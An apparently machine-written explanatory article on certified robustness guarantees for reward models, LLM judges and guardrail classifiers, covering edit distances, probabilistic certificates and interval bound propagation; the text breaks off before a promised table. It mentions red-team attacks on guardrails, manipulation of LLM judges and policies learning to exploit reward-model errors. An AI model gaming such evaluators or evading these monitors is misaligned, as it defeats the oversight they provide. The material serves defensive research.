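# Certified robustness guarantees for language model evaluators

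## What are language model evaluators, and what does a robustness certificate promise?

A language model evaluator is a model that reads a text and returns a score, a preference or a class. Developers use the result to train another model, to rank several models, or to filter what reaches a user. Earlier evaluation relied on expert graders and on formulas that count overlapping words. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts were costly and hard to scale, while the formulas missed most of what separates a good text from a bad one. Language models seemed likely to read almost as carefully as experts, at a cost closer to that of the formulas.

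Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that a typo or a synonym in the right place can dramatically change the output of a neural network that reads text. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no edit within a stated limit changes the verdict on a given text. Researchers developed such proofs first for image classifiers and later for text classifiers. How much of that work applies to evaluators depends a good deal on what the evaluators read and what they return.

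### Reward models, judges and guardrail classifiers

A reward model is an evaluator whose score another model learns to raise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy (the model being trained) writes responses, and the reward model gives each one a numerical score. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) defines that score as r = R(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, and describes the reward model as a kind of text classifier. Developers fit R to pairs of responses, each labeled with the one that a person or another model preferred. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that y₁ is preferred to y₂ at σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Only differences in score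 affect this probability, so the scale has no natural zero and no ceiling. According to *Open Rubric System* (2026), this single-number design is still the standard in RLHF, though it combines quite different kinds of preferences into one score.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, gives a current example. The developers took the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, added a linear layer that turns its last hidden state into one number, and trained the result on 82,000 preference pairs. During RLHF, this reward model receives the question and the policy's final answer, but not the reasoning before it. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt. The training algorithm subtracts the mean of their scores from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the credit an answer gets depends on how its score compares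 with the other seven.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare texts. Gu and colleagues describe the model as generating its evaluation from a text x joined to a context C (instructions, criteria, perhaps worked examples). Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, sort judges by how many texts they receive at once. A judge given one text assesses it on its own, a judge given two states a preference, and a judge given more ranks them. The output is generated text, which other software has to parse.

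Researchers usually use judges to score benchmarks. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical language models, GPT-5.1 reads a clinical case, a model's response and one criterion written by experts, then returns true or false with a short rationale. It repeats this for thirty criteria per case. Developers also use judges for oversight. Anthropic has used a toolbox named Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model plays out test scenarios with the model under study, and a judge model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour.

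Guardrail classifiers label prompts or outputs in live traffic as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. A linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activations, screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate language model. Both stages assess the response together with its prompt. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic.

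Systems respond to a flag in different ways. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the request goes to Opus 5, a less capable model. A false positive therefore gives a harmless user a somewhat worse answer, while a false negative may give real help to someone building a weapon. Other companies have comparable screens. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that Google DeepMind uses activation probes in Gemini to guard against cyber misuse, and that OpenAI uses a fast topical classifier backed by a reasoning model.

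*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) and Al Masoud and colleagues' survey of 45 studies both find that people who want a particular verdict can manipulate LLM judges.

### Tokens, edits and distances

A proof about small changes needs a way to measure their size. For images, researchers can add up the changes in pixel values. Words can't be subtracted from one another the way pixel values can, so researchers count the edits to a text instead.

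*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) defines a token as a contiguous chunk of characters, such as a word or part of a word. An edit deletes, inserts or substitutes one token. The edit distance between two texts, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Hamming distance, a cruder measure, is the number of positions at which two texts differ, and is defined only for texts of the same length.

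Take the five-word sentence "the bridge is safe today" and edit it one word at a time:

| Edit | Text afterwards | Edit distance from the original | Hamming distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the bridge is safe today | 0 | 0 |
| insert "old" | the old bridge is safe today | 1 | undefined |
| substitute "closed" for "safe" | the old bridge is closed today | 2 | undefined |
| delete "today" | the old bridge is closed | 3 | 4 |

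The last row has five words again, so the Hamming distance is defined, but it is larger than the edit distance. The inserted word moved "bridge" and "is" one place to the right, so Hamming distance counts both as changed even though the words themselves are the same.

A short recursion computes the edit distance between two texts. If their first tokens match, the distance is the same as the distance between the remainders. If they differ, the distance is one plus the smallest of the three distances that result from removing the first token of one text, of the other, or of both. When one text runs out, the distance is the number of tokens left in the other.

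The scope of a certificate depends on the choice of token and distance measure. The token is part of the description of the attacker and need not match how the model splits text. Huang and colleagues count whole words in their experiments, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues count characters, so a guarantee for two edits covers far more in the first case. A certificate for Hamming distance covers only substitutions, and Huang and colleagues note that inserting a single word invalidates it.

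### The formal definition

Let f be the evaluator, x a text, d a distance and r a whole number. A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that

for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x).

The certified radius at x is the largest r for which the method can produce that proof. It applies only to x, and any other text needs its own calculation and may get a radius of zero. The threat model consists of the distance, the radius and the part of the input that the attacker controls. In *ClinConsensus*, for example, the medical model under test writes the response but not the case description or the criterion, so a sensible threat model would let only the response vary.

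For an LLM judge, f has to include every step from text to verdict. *ClinConsensus* treats a reply that its software cannot parse as an unmet criterion. An edit that made the judge's reply unparseable would therefore flip a "true" verdict, just as an edit that changed the judge's assessment would, and a proof about the language model alone would not cover the parsing failure.

Requiring the output to stay exactly the same suits a class or a preference, but it poorly suits a reward model, whose score changes slightly under almost any edit. A certificate can instead guarantee that answer A stays ahead of answer B, or that a score stays above a threshold. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, look for the lowest score that any text within the allowed distance can receive, and certify the input if that minimum is at or above a threshold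 τ. For a detector of harmful prompts, this guarantees that a harmful prompt stays flagged after the edits, though a harmless one could still become flagged. A reward model would need an upper bound instead, to limit how much a few edits can raise a poor answer's score. Chen and colleagues' bound also assumes a score with a known range, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The *Nemotron-Cascade* rewards are unbounded, so they would have to be clipped or transformed to fit a fixed range before this kind of bound could apply.

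A robustness certificate does not guarantee that the verdict is correct. A guardrail classifier that labelled every text harmless would have an unlimited certified radius on every text, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model judges correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it judges correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and it falls as r grows, sometimes steeply. On AG-News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic, Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify 38.80% of test items at one character edit and 13.93% at two.

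This kind of robustness usually also lowers clean accuracy somewhat. On film reviews averaging 231 words, Huang and colleagues' certified classifier is 88.26% accurate, compared with 93.47% for the same kind of model without certification, and its median certified radius is two words. On satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, accuracy drops less, from 94.22% to 92.07%, and the median radius is eight words, about 2% of the article. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on one word such as "not", which would explain why film reviews are harder.

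### Soundness, completeness and probability

A certification method takes a text and a radius and returns "verified" or "not verified". It is sound if it never returns "verified" when some edit within the radius would change the verdict. It is complete if it returns "not verified" only when such an edit exists. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness for neural networks, describes soundness as having no false positives and completeness as having no false negatives.

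Soundness makes a certificate a proof, so nobody gives it up entirely. But Li and colleagues report that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known method can do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Approximation is also hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the true radius. Practical methods are therefore incomplete. They compute a pessimistic bound and answer "not verified" whenever the bound is too weak to decide. A certified radius of zero may mean that one edit flips the verdict, or only that the bound was too loose to rule this out.

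Soundness can also be either deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic method, such as Abad Rocamora and colleagues' calculation for convolutional networks, never issues a false certificate, while a probabilistic method is allowed a small probability α of doing so. Randomized smoothing replaces a model with its average or majority verdict over randomly altered copies of the input. It is probabilistic because it estimates that verdict from a finite sample. *RS-Del* (2023), an earlier edit-distance method for sequence classifiers, states its certificate with probability 1 − α, and Huang and colleagues do the same, using 4,000 samples per text and 95% confidence.

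The 95% refers to the sampling that produced the certificate, not to an attacker's chance of failure. Across many texts, at most about one in twenty should end up with an invalid certificate. A text with a valid certificate is safe from every edit within the radius. A developer who certifies a million verdicts could still have up to about 50,000 invalid certificates, and a smaller α requires more samples or yields a smaller radius.

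### Why tests cannot stand in for proof

The usual way to test an evaluator is to attack it and count how often it fails. An attack that finds an edit that changes the verdict proves the evaluator is not robust on that text, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker may have missed such an edit.

Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose an evaluator judges 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly. The best available attack, allowed two edits, flips 200 of those verdicts, and a certification method proves 400 of them safe at radius two. The evaluator's true accuracy under two-edit attacks is then between 40% and 70%. The remaining 300 verdicts are unresolved, and a better attack or a tighter proof could reduce that number. Li and colleagues likewise describe attacks as over-estimating robustness and certification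 as under-estimating it.

Testing every permitted edit would amount to a proof, and this is conceivable for very small radii. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, substituting one word in a 40-word text can produce about two million texts, and substituting two can produce nearly two trillion. Huang and colleagues calculate that, for the news articles with a median radius of eight words, the typical certificate covers more than 10^54 texts.

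Large testing efforts on deployed guardrails show the same limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that in over 1,700 hours of attempts against their final system, no participant found a single approach that defeated it on all eight target questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but the paid testing programme had also found no complete break in an earlier version, and experts outside the programme did find one. Failed attacks are even less informative against defences that use randomness because, as Chen and colleagues argue, the noise can make successful attacks harder to find without eliminating them.

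### What researchers have certified so far

A search of the arXiv preprint server for papers posted since June 2025 found no edit-distance certificate for a reward model or an LLM judge, deployed or not. The search may have missed some, and companies don't have to publish their work. The recent work it found on reward models is empirical. For example, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trains reward models to resist manipulation and then counts how often an altered text outscores the original, which again gives an upper bound.

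The closest certificates are for safety detectors, a type of guardrail classifier. Chen and colleagues certify detectors built on GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, but only against substitutions. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the GPT-4o detector reaches an average radius of 2.02 tokens. They also sketch a certificate for a language model's answers, in which an oracle acts as the evaluator and labels each answer safe or unsafe. The proof assumes these labels are correct, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the evaluator. The certificates for insertions and deletions are for ordinary text classifiers. Huang and colleagues certify models for spam, sentiment, news topics and unreliable news, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify smaller convolutional networks.

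Reward models are probably missing from this list partly because certifying their scores would take so much computation. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports training for around 800 steps with a batch size of 128 and eight answers per prompt. If the batch counts prompts, the reward model scored roughly 820,000 answers. At Huang and colleagues' 4,000 samples per certificate, certifying every score would take more than three billion passes through a 72-billion-parameter model. The answers can also be up to 12,000 tokens long, while the texts in Huang and colleagues' five datasets average between 38 and 385 words.

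## Should a verdict stay the same when the text is edited?

A proof that no two-word edit changes a verdict is useful only if no two-word edit should change it. This is often a fair assumption for film reviews, since replacing "dull" with "boring" leaves a negative review negative. The assumption fails for arithmetic, because changing one digit turns a right answer into a wrong one. A grader that misses this change is a bad grader even if it is robust.

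The assumption holds only roughly, even for synonyms. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives the example of "the whole race of human kind", which changes meaning when "competition" replaces "race". *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of small spelling-level changes to French texts, used human reviewers to check whether the edits left the right answer unchanged. The reviewers rejected any version that changed a number or deleted a negation. Three of them rated 420 versions separately and agreed unanimously on 98.33%. People can evidently tell which small edits matter, at least when the edits are this mild, but they have to read the text to do so, because the number of edits doesn't show whether the right answer has changed.

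### One wrong digit

Suppose the question is 3/4 + 7/4 and the expected answer is 5/2.

| Answer given | Character edits from "5/2" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 5/2. | 1 | yes |
| 5/3 | 1 | no |
| −5/2 | 1 | no |
| 5 / 2 | 2 | yes |
| 2.5 | 3 | yes |
| two and a half | 14 | yes |

If the correct answer is "5/2", a grader that accepts it with a certified radius of one edit is also guaranteed to accept the wrong answers "5/3" and "−5/2". A grader that only compares strings wrongly rejects "2.5", which equals 5/2.

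Real checkers sometimes change their verdict when an edit leaves the answer correct, and sometimes keep it when an edit makes the answer wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checks that supply rewards in training. In one audit it cites, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Many rejections of correct answers come from trivial differences. *TinyV* (2025) lists a missing space in "f(x) = 2 x" and "∞" written for "+∞". The audit also found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

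The balance of errors depends on the checker. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

### The semantic ceiling

Chen and colleagues, whose certificates for harmful-prompt detectors came up earlier, turn this problem into a bound. They imagine an oracle O that always judges correctly whether a request is unsafe. A critical-information set is a set of token positions whose content is jointly necessary for the unsafe verdict. If all of that content disappears, so does the harmful meaning. Let K be the size of the smallest such set. Some choice of K edits then makes the request harmless, so the true verdict cannot be constant over K edits:

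largest radius at which the true verdict is constant ≤ K − 1.

In the example, a request is unsafe only if it contains both a harmful action and a target, so K is two and the ceiling is one. The edits have to remove the information, so replacing a critical word with a synonym doesn't count.

Chen and colleagues annotated K by hand for 50 AdvBench requests and got an average ceiling of 2.12 tokens. Their GPT-4o detector's average radius, 2.02, is close to that ceiling. When they repeated each request so that it appeared five times, the ceiling rose to 14.60, because an editor has to remove every copy of the critical words. Redundancy raises the ceiling, but length alone does not necessarily do so. The answer "5/2" has no redundancy, so K is one, the ceiling is zero, and no radius is worth certifying.

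All of this concerns the true verdict. A learned detector may go on flagging a request after the harmful meaning has gone, and its certified radius can then exceed K − 1. The ceiling limits the detector only under a consistency condition. Write g(y) for the detector's score and τ for the threshold above which it flags a text. For every text y in the neighbourhood of the original request x,

g(y) ≥ τ must imply O(y) = O(x).

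Suppose a detector meets this consistency condition, so every text it flags is harmful, and also has a certificate for K edits around a flagged text. Some text within K edits is harmless. The certificate guarantees that the detector flags this text too, which violates the condition. A certified radius of K or more therefore proves that the detector flags at least one harmless text nearby. Whether this false positive matters depends on what the detector is for.

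### Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes the two ways a classifier can fail when an input is changed by no more than a fixed distance. It is too sensitive if its output changes when the true label doesn't, and too invariant if its output stays the same when the true label changes.

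They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input that shares x's true label is closer to x than every input with a different label. Edit distance is misaligned in the table above, where the wrong "5/3" is closer to "5/2" than the correct "2.5" is. No single radius works with a misaligned distance. A radius small enough to exclude the nearest wrong answer also excludes correct rewrites further away, so the classifier may still be too sensitive to those. A larger radius includes the wrong answer and makes the classifier too invariant. Researchers can't easily fix this by finding a better distance. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned one is as hard as solving the original task, because a classifier could then label any input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

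Their experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate when every pixel may shift by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images altered automatically within that limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human labellers only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof was still correct, but people often no longer saw the original digit in the altered images.

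Choosing a radius smaller than 0.4 helps less than one might expect. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to resist very small changes, below 0.1, were more prone to excessive invariance than undefended models. Training therefore seems to make models invariant to larger changes than the ones they were trained to resist.

The same thing happens in text. Chen, Ji and Evans trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using SAFER, a certified method that trains on random synonym replacements. They then measured how often an attacker succeeded by swapping in synonyms, which should leave the verdict alone, and by swapping in one antonym, which should usually reverse it. These are the results for the language model RoBERTa:

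| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

To reduce antonym errors, the balanced method pulls the model's internal representations of a sentence and its synonym version together and pushes the representation of the antonym version away. Antonym errors fall well below the ordinary level, but the model also loses most of its protection against synonym substitutions.

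Later work on images found a similar compromise. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit classifier simultaneously on images altered without changing the digit and images altered so that the digit changed. It reached 79.0% accuracy on the first kind and 71.0% on the second, compared with 88.9% and 57.9% when trained on the first kind alone. Training on one kind after the other did not work, and an algorithm's labels for the second kind were so unreliable that ten people had to relabel 500 images. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, report preliminary gains on both kinds from using a learned distance measure. The trade-off now looks less severe than it did in 2020, but people still have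 to decide which changes matter.

LLM judges already tend to keep their verdicts when a text is edited, even without certified training. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. They set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits, such as reformatting or reordering. The judges then kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits on average, but changed them on only 31.9% of edits that made a claim overreach. All seven would therefore have scored well on a test of stability alone. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21.0% of the time. Stronger judges may do better, since most of the seven were small, cheap models and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the overreaching edits.

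### Properties that a certificate could prove

The table lists several properties, including keeping the output fixed. In it, x is a prompt, y is a response, and y′ is any version of y that the permitted edits can produce. R is the score, f is the class, and q is the true quality of a response.

| Property | What must hold for every permitted edit | Suits | What someone has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
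| Invariant class | f(y′) = f(y) | sentiment and topic labels; graders, over equivalent rewrites only | edits that keep the right class |
| Bounded score change | −δ ≤ R(x, y′) − R(x, y) ≤ δ | scores on a fixed scale | δ, and edits that barely affect quality |
| Preserved preference | if R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂), then R(x, y₁′) > R(x, y₂′) | judges that compare answers; reward models used for ranking | neutral edits, and which answers may change |
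| No unearned increase | if q(x, y′) ≤ q(x, y), then R(x, y′) ≤ R(x, y) + δ | reward models in training | true quality, or a stand-in for it |
| Harmful stays flagged | if f(x) = harmful, then f(x′) = harmful | guardrail classifiers | edits open to the attacker |

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) shows how some of these properties relate. Lipschitz robustness, which is stronger still, limits the change in score to L times the size of the edit. It implies a bounded change with δ = Lr at radius r, but a bounded change does not imply Lipschitz robustness. The weaker property can be provable when the stronger one is not. None of the paper's small image classifiers satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any test image, but those trained towards it satisfied the weaker bound on 97% to 100% of images.

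For a reward model, δ is hard to choose because a score matters only relative to the other answers' scores. *Nemotron-Cascade* compares answers in groups of eight. A half-point change is minor if the eight scores span five points, but it can reorder all of them if they span half a point.

Requiring only that the preference stay the same avoids this difficulty, and a bound on score changes is enough to prove that it does. If each score can move by at most δ, the better answer can lose δ while the worse one gains δ, so the order stays the same whenever the original gap exceeds 2δ. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) also prefer rankings in *reWordBench*, a test of reward models on altered inputs, but for a different reason. Putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, so a slightly lower score would be fair. If both answers get the quotation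 marks, their order should stay the same. A certificate against an attacker would have to cover a harder case, in which the attacker edits only the worse answer to raise its score.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On ordinary chat prompts, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 90.5% on the original inputs but rose from 78.3% to 82.6% on altered ones, a tradeoff many developers would accept. On safety prompts, the drop in accuracy caused by alterations shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, so the model became more robust by that measure. But its accuracy fell on both the original safety prompts (from 84.6% to 78.9%) and the altered ones (from 75.3% to 73.1%).

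For judges, the hard part is deciding which edits are neutral. In the study of scientific claims, three annotators readily agreed that changes of format, register and word order were harmless. Their agreement on added elaboration was only 0.404, far below the 0.75 that the researchers had required in advance, so the researchers dropped those edits. A certificate covering "harmless additions" would rely on a category that careful readers don't agree on. The problem is easier for mathematical graders because algebra determines which rewrites are equivalent, but these graders also need a guarantee that they reject every answer with a different value.

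Guardrails have the easiest specification because the guarantee can cover harmful requests alone, as in erase-and-check, which examines shortened versions of a prompt. But the guarantee can force a detector to flag harmless prompts that are close to harmful ones. "How do I treat a poisoning?" is one word away from "How do I cause a poisoning?", so a detector with a certified radius of one word on the second question must also flag the first. Developers can measure the false-positive rate and decide how high a rate they will tolerate.

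Reward models need the one-sided bound most, because the policy learns to do whatever raises its score. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongly accepted answers that the policy can learn to produce may stall or wreck it. But the condition in the table refers to true quality, which is what the reward model is meant to estimate. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the goal as a reward that is insensitive to attributes, such as length, that do not affect true quality.

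*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric as a stand-in for true quality. A language model lists the attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, and to call two answers a tie when both appear under an unrelated question. This improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. Training can tolerate some mistakes in the rubric, but a proof based on the same rubric would contain all of them.

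Another option is to leave true quality out of the guarantee and limit every score increase, whether or not the edit improves the text. The drawback is that a real correction, from "5/3" to "5/2", could then raise the score by no more than δ. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does something similar for search engines. It certifies that no document ranked below position K (here a rank, unrelated to the critical tokens) can enter the top K through synonym substitutions, even if every word changes. To prove this, it is enough to show that the highest score any such document could reach is below the score of the document at position K. The guarantee doesn't cover documents that fall in the ranking, and a table of synonyms fully specifies the allowed edits. The same guarantee would suit a reward model that picks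 the best of several answers, provided that a synonym table fairly describes what the policy can change.

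## Can guarantees be computed through the layers of the network?

A synonym table specifies every text an attacker can produce, but it usually allows far too many to score one by one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace each word of a film review with any of up to eight similar words, which gave the median review 10^31 versions. Their method, interval bound propagation, covers all of these versions in one calculation. It passes ranges of values through the network, rather than the exact values for one text, and produces a range for the output. If the whole range lies on one side of the decision threshold, no permitted version can change the verdict.

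The method of computing guarantees through a network's layers came from image classification and works well on small networks. Current evaluators are large transformers, and the ranges of possible values get wider at every layer.

### From synonyms to intervals

A network represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. For each position in the text, the method takes the vectors of all permitted words and finds the smallest and largest value of each coordinate:

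ℓⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S.

S is the set of permitted words, including the original one, and φ(w)ⱼ is coordinate j of the vector for w. The intervals from ℓⱼ to uⱼ form a box that contains the vector of every permitted word.

Take the two-word review "great film" and a toy network whose word vectors have two coordinates.

| Original word | Permitted words and their vectors | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
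|---|---|---|---|
| great | great (3, 1), superb (4, 2), fine (2, 0) | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| film | film (0, 1), movie (1, 0) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The network adds the two word vectors to get (v₁, v₂). It then computes two hidden values, a = ReLU(v₁ − v₂) and b = ReLU(v₁ + v₂), where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. The score is a + b − 1, and a score above zero means a positive review.

Each step turns intervals into intervals. The smallest possible value of v₁ − v₂ is the smallest v₁ minus the largest v₂, or 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU raises to 0. The largest is 5 − 0 = 5. The other steps work the same way.

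| Quantity | Computed interval | Actual range over the six permitted texts |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| v₂ | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| a | 0 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| b | 2 to 8 | 3 to 7 |
| score | 1 to 12 | 3 to 9 |

The computed score is never below 1, so all six texts get a positive verdict. This is a certificate, and computing it did not require scoring any of the six texts.

If the network subtracts 3 at the end instead of 1, the six texts score between 1 and 7, so the verdict is still always positive. But the computed interval now runs from −1 to 10, so the method returns "not verified". The interval is too wide because the method tracks the range of each number but not how the numbers depend on each other. As a result, the box for "great" contains the point (2, 2), which takes its first coordinate from "fine" and its second from "superb" and is not the vector of any word. Also, the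 lowest value of a is computed with v₂ = 3 and the lowest value of b with v₂ = 0, although no text has both.

Real networks need rules for a few more operations. For a linear layer with weights w and constant c, the output interval has its midpoint at w·(ℓ + u)/2 + c and extends |w|·(u − ℓ)/2 to either side. The absolute value means that widths always add up and never cancel. An increasing function such as ReLU applies to the two endpoints. For a product of two uncertain numbers, it is enough to multiply the endpoints in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the largest possible weight for item c is

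exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), with the sum over all other items j.

### The first certified text classifiers

Jia and colleagues used these rules both to certify models and to train them. Their training objective is (1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper bound on the loss over all permitted texts), where κ sets the balance. They started training with boxes shrunk to a point and gradually expanded them to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 points.

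They tested the method on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. For each SNLI sentence pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They also attacked each model by searching for harmful substitutions.

| Dataset and model, trained with intervals | Correct after the attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 70.5% | 68.9% |
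| IMDB, convolutional network | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM (reads word by word) | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, small attention model | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The two columns are close, so hardly any verdicts remain unresolved. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. The drawback was a drop in clean accuracy, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the summed-vector model on SNLI.

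Using interval bounds, Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of reviews for a normally trained convolutional network. Adding randomly altered reviews to the training data raised accuracy under attack to 35.2%, but certified accuracy only to 0.3%. A model therefore has to be trained for interval certificates. Someone who pays for access to a general language model and uses it as a judge cannot add them afterwards.

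Giving all synonyms the same vector would be simpler and would ensure that swapping them changes nothing, but it would also give words with opposite meanings the same vector, because chains of synonyms can connect them. When Jia and colleagues linked each word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

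Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, developed a similar method at about the same time for attackers with a limited number of substitutions. A plain box does not suit this limit, because a box that allows a change at any position also allows changes at all positions at once. They started instead with the vectors p₁, p₂, … of all texts that differ from the original x by one substitution. For a limit of δ substitutions, they moved each of these δ times as far from x. A text with δ substitutions at different positions is the average of δ of these stretched points:

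x + Σ(pᵢ − x) = (1/δ) Σ [x + δ(pᵢ − x)].

Every permitted text therefore lies within the shape that has x and the stretched points as its corners. The method passes each corner through the first layer and uses ordinary intervals from there on.

Their typo experiment on short film-review sentences allowed up to three changes, each to an adjacent key on the keyboard. This gave at most 1.4 million versions of a sentence, few enough to try them all.

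| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Correct after a standard attack | Correct on every permitted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On attacked examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With intervals | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Exhaustive checking shows that the second model fails on about two thirds of the sentences that survived the attack, although it looks slightly more robust than the third model when judged by the attack alone. The difference between exhaustive checking and the attack was much smaller for synonyms, 74.6% against 76.5%, because the attack had far fewer versions to miss.

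### Depth and attention

All of these networks were shallow, and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues expected the bounds to loosen as layers were added. Jia and colleagues had already seen a possible sign of this in the LSTM, where a value passes through one step per word. They suggest that the bounds loosen over these many steps, which would help explain why the LSTM did worse than the convolutional network.

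Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, add a second difficulty because their attention layers repeatedly multiply uncertain numbers that are related to one another. An attention layer computes three vectors for each position, called the query, key and value, which all depend on the same text. It takes the dot product of each query with every key, and softmax turns the results into weights. The output at each position is a weighted average of the values.

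Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds when quantities depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 2, then x times x lies between 0 and 4, but multiplying the intervals gives −2 to 4 because it treats the two factors as unrelated. Softmax has a similar problem. If two attention scores each lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound on each weight is 0.73, so the bounds allow the weights to sum to 1.46, although attention weights always sum to 1.

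Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, reduced this slack with linear bounds, which keep each value between two linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers. In the toy network that subtracts 3, ReLU(z) is never less than z, so a ≥ v₁ − v₂. The sum v₁ + v₂ is always positive, so b = v₁ + v₂. The score is then at least

(v₁ − v₂) + (v₁ + v₂) − 3 = 2v₁ − 3 ≥ 1.

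The v₂ terms cancel, and linear bounds prove the verdict that intervals could not. For a product xy, Shi and colleagues use the fact that (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ) cannot be negative, which rearranges to

xy ≥ ℓᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓℓᵧ.

A similar inequality gives the upper bound. The method handles the division in softmax by first bounding 1/y and then treating the division as multiplication by 1/y.

They trained small transformers from scratch to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. For each position in a sentence, they calculated how far that word's vector could move, in ordinary straight-line (ℓ₂) distance, without changing the verdict. They also tried every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that did change it, which gives an upper bound on the true radius. These are averages over ten test sentences:

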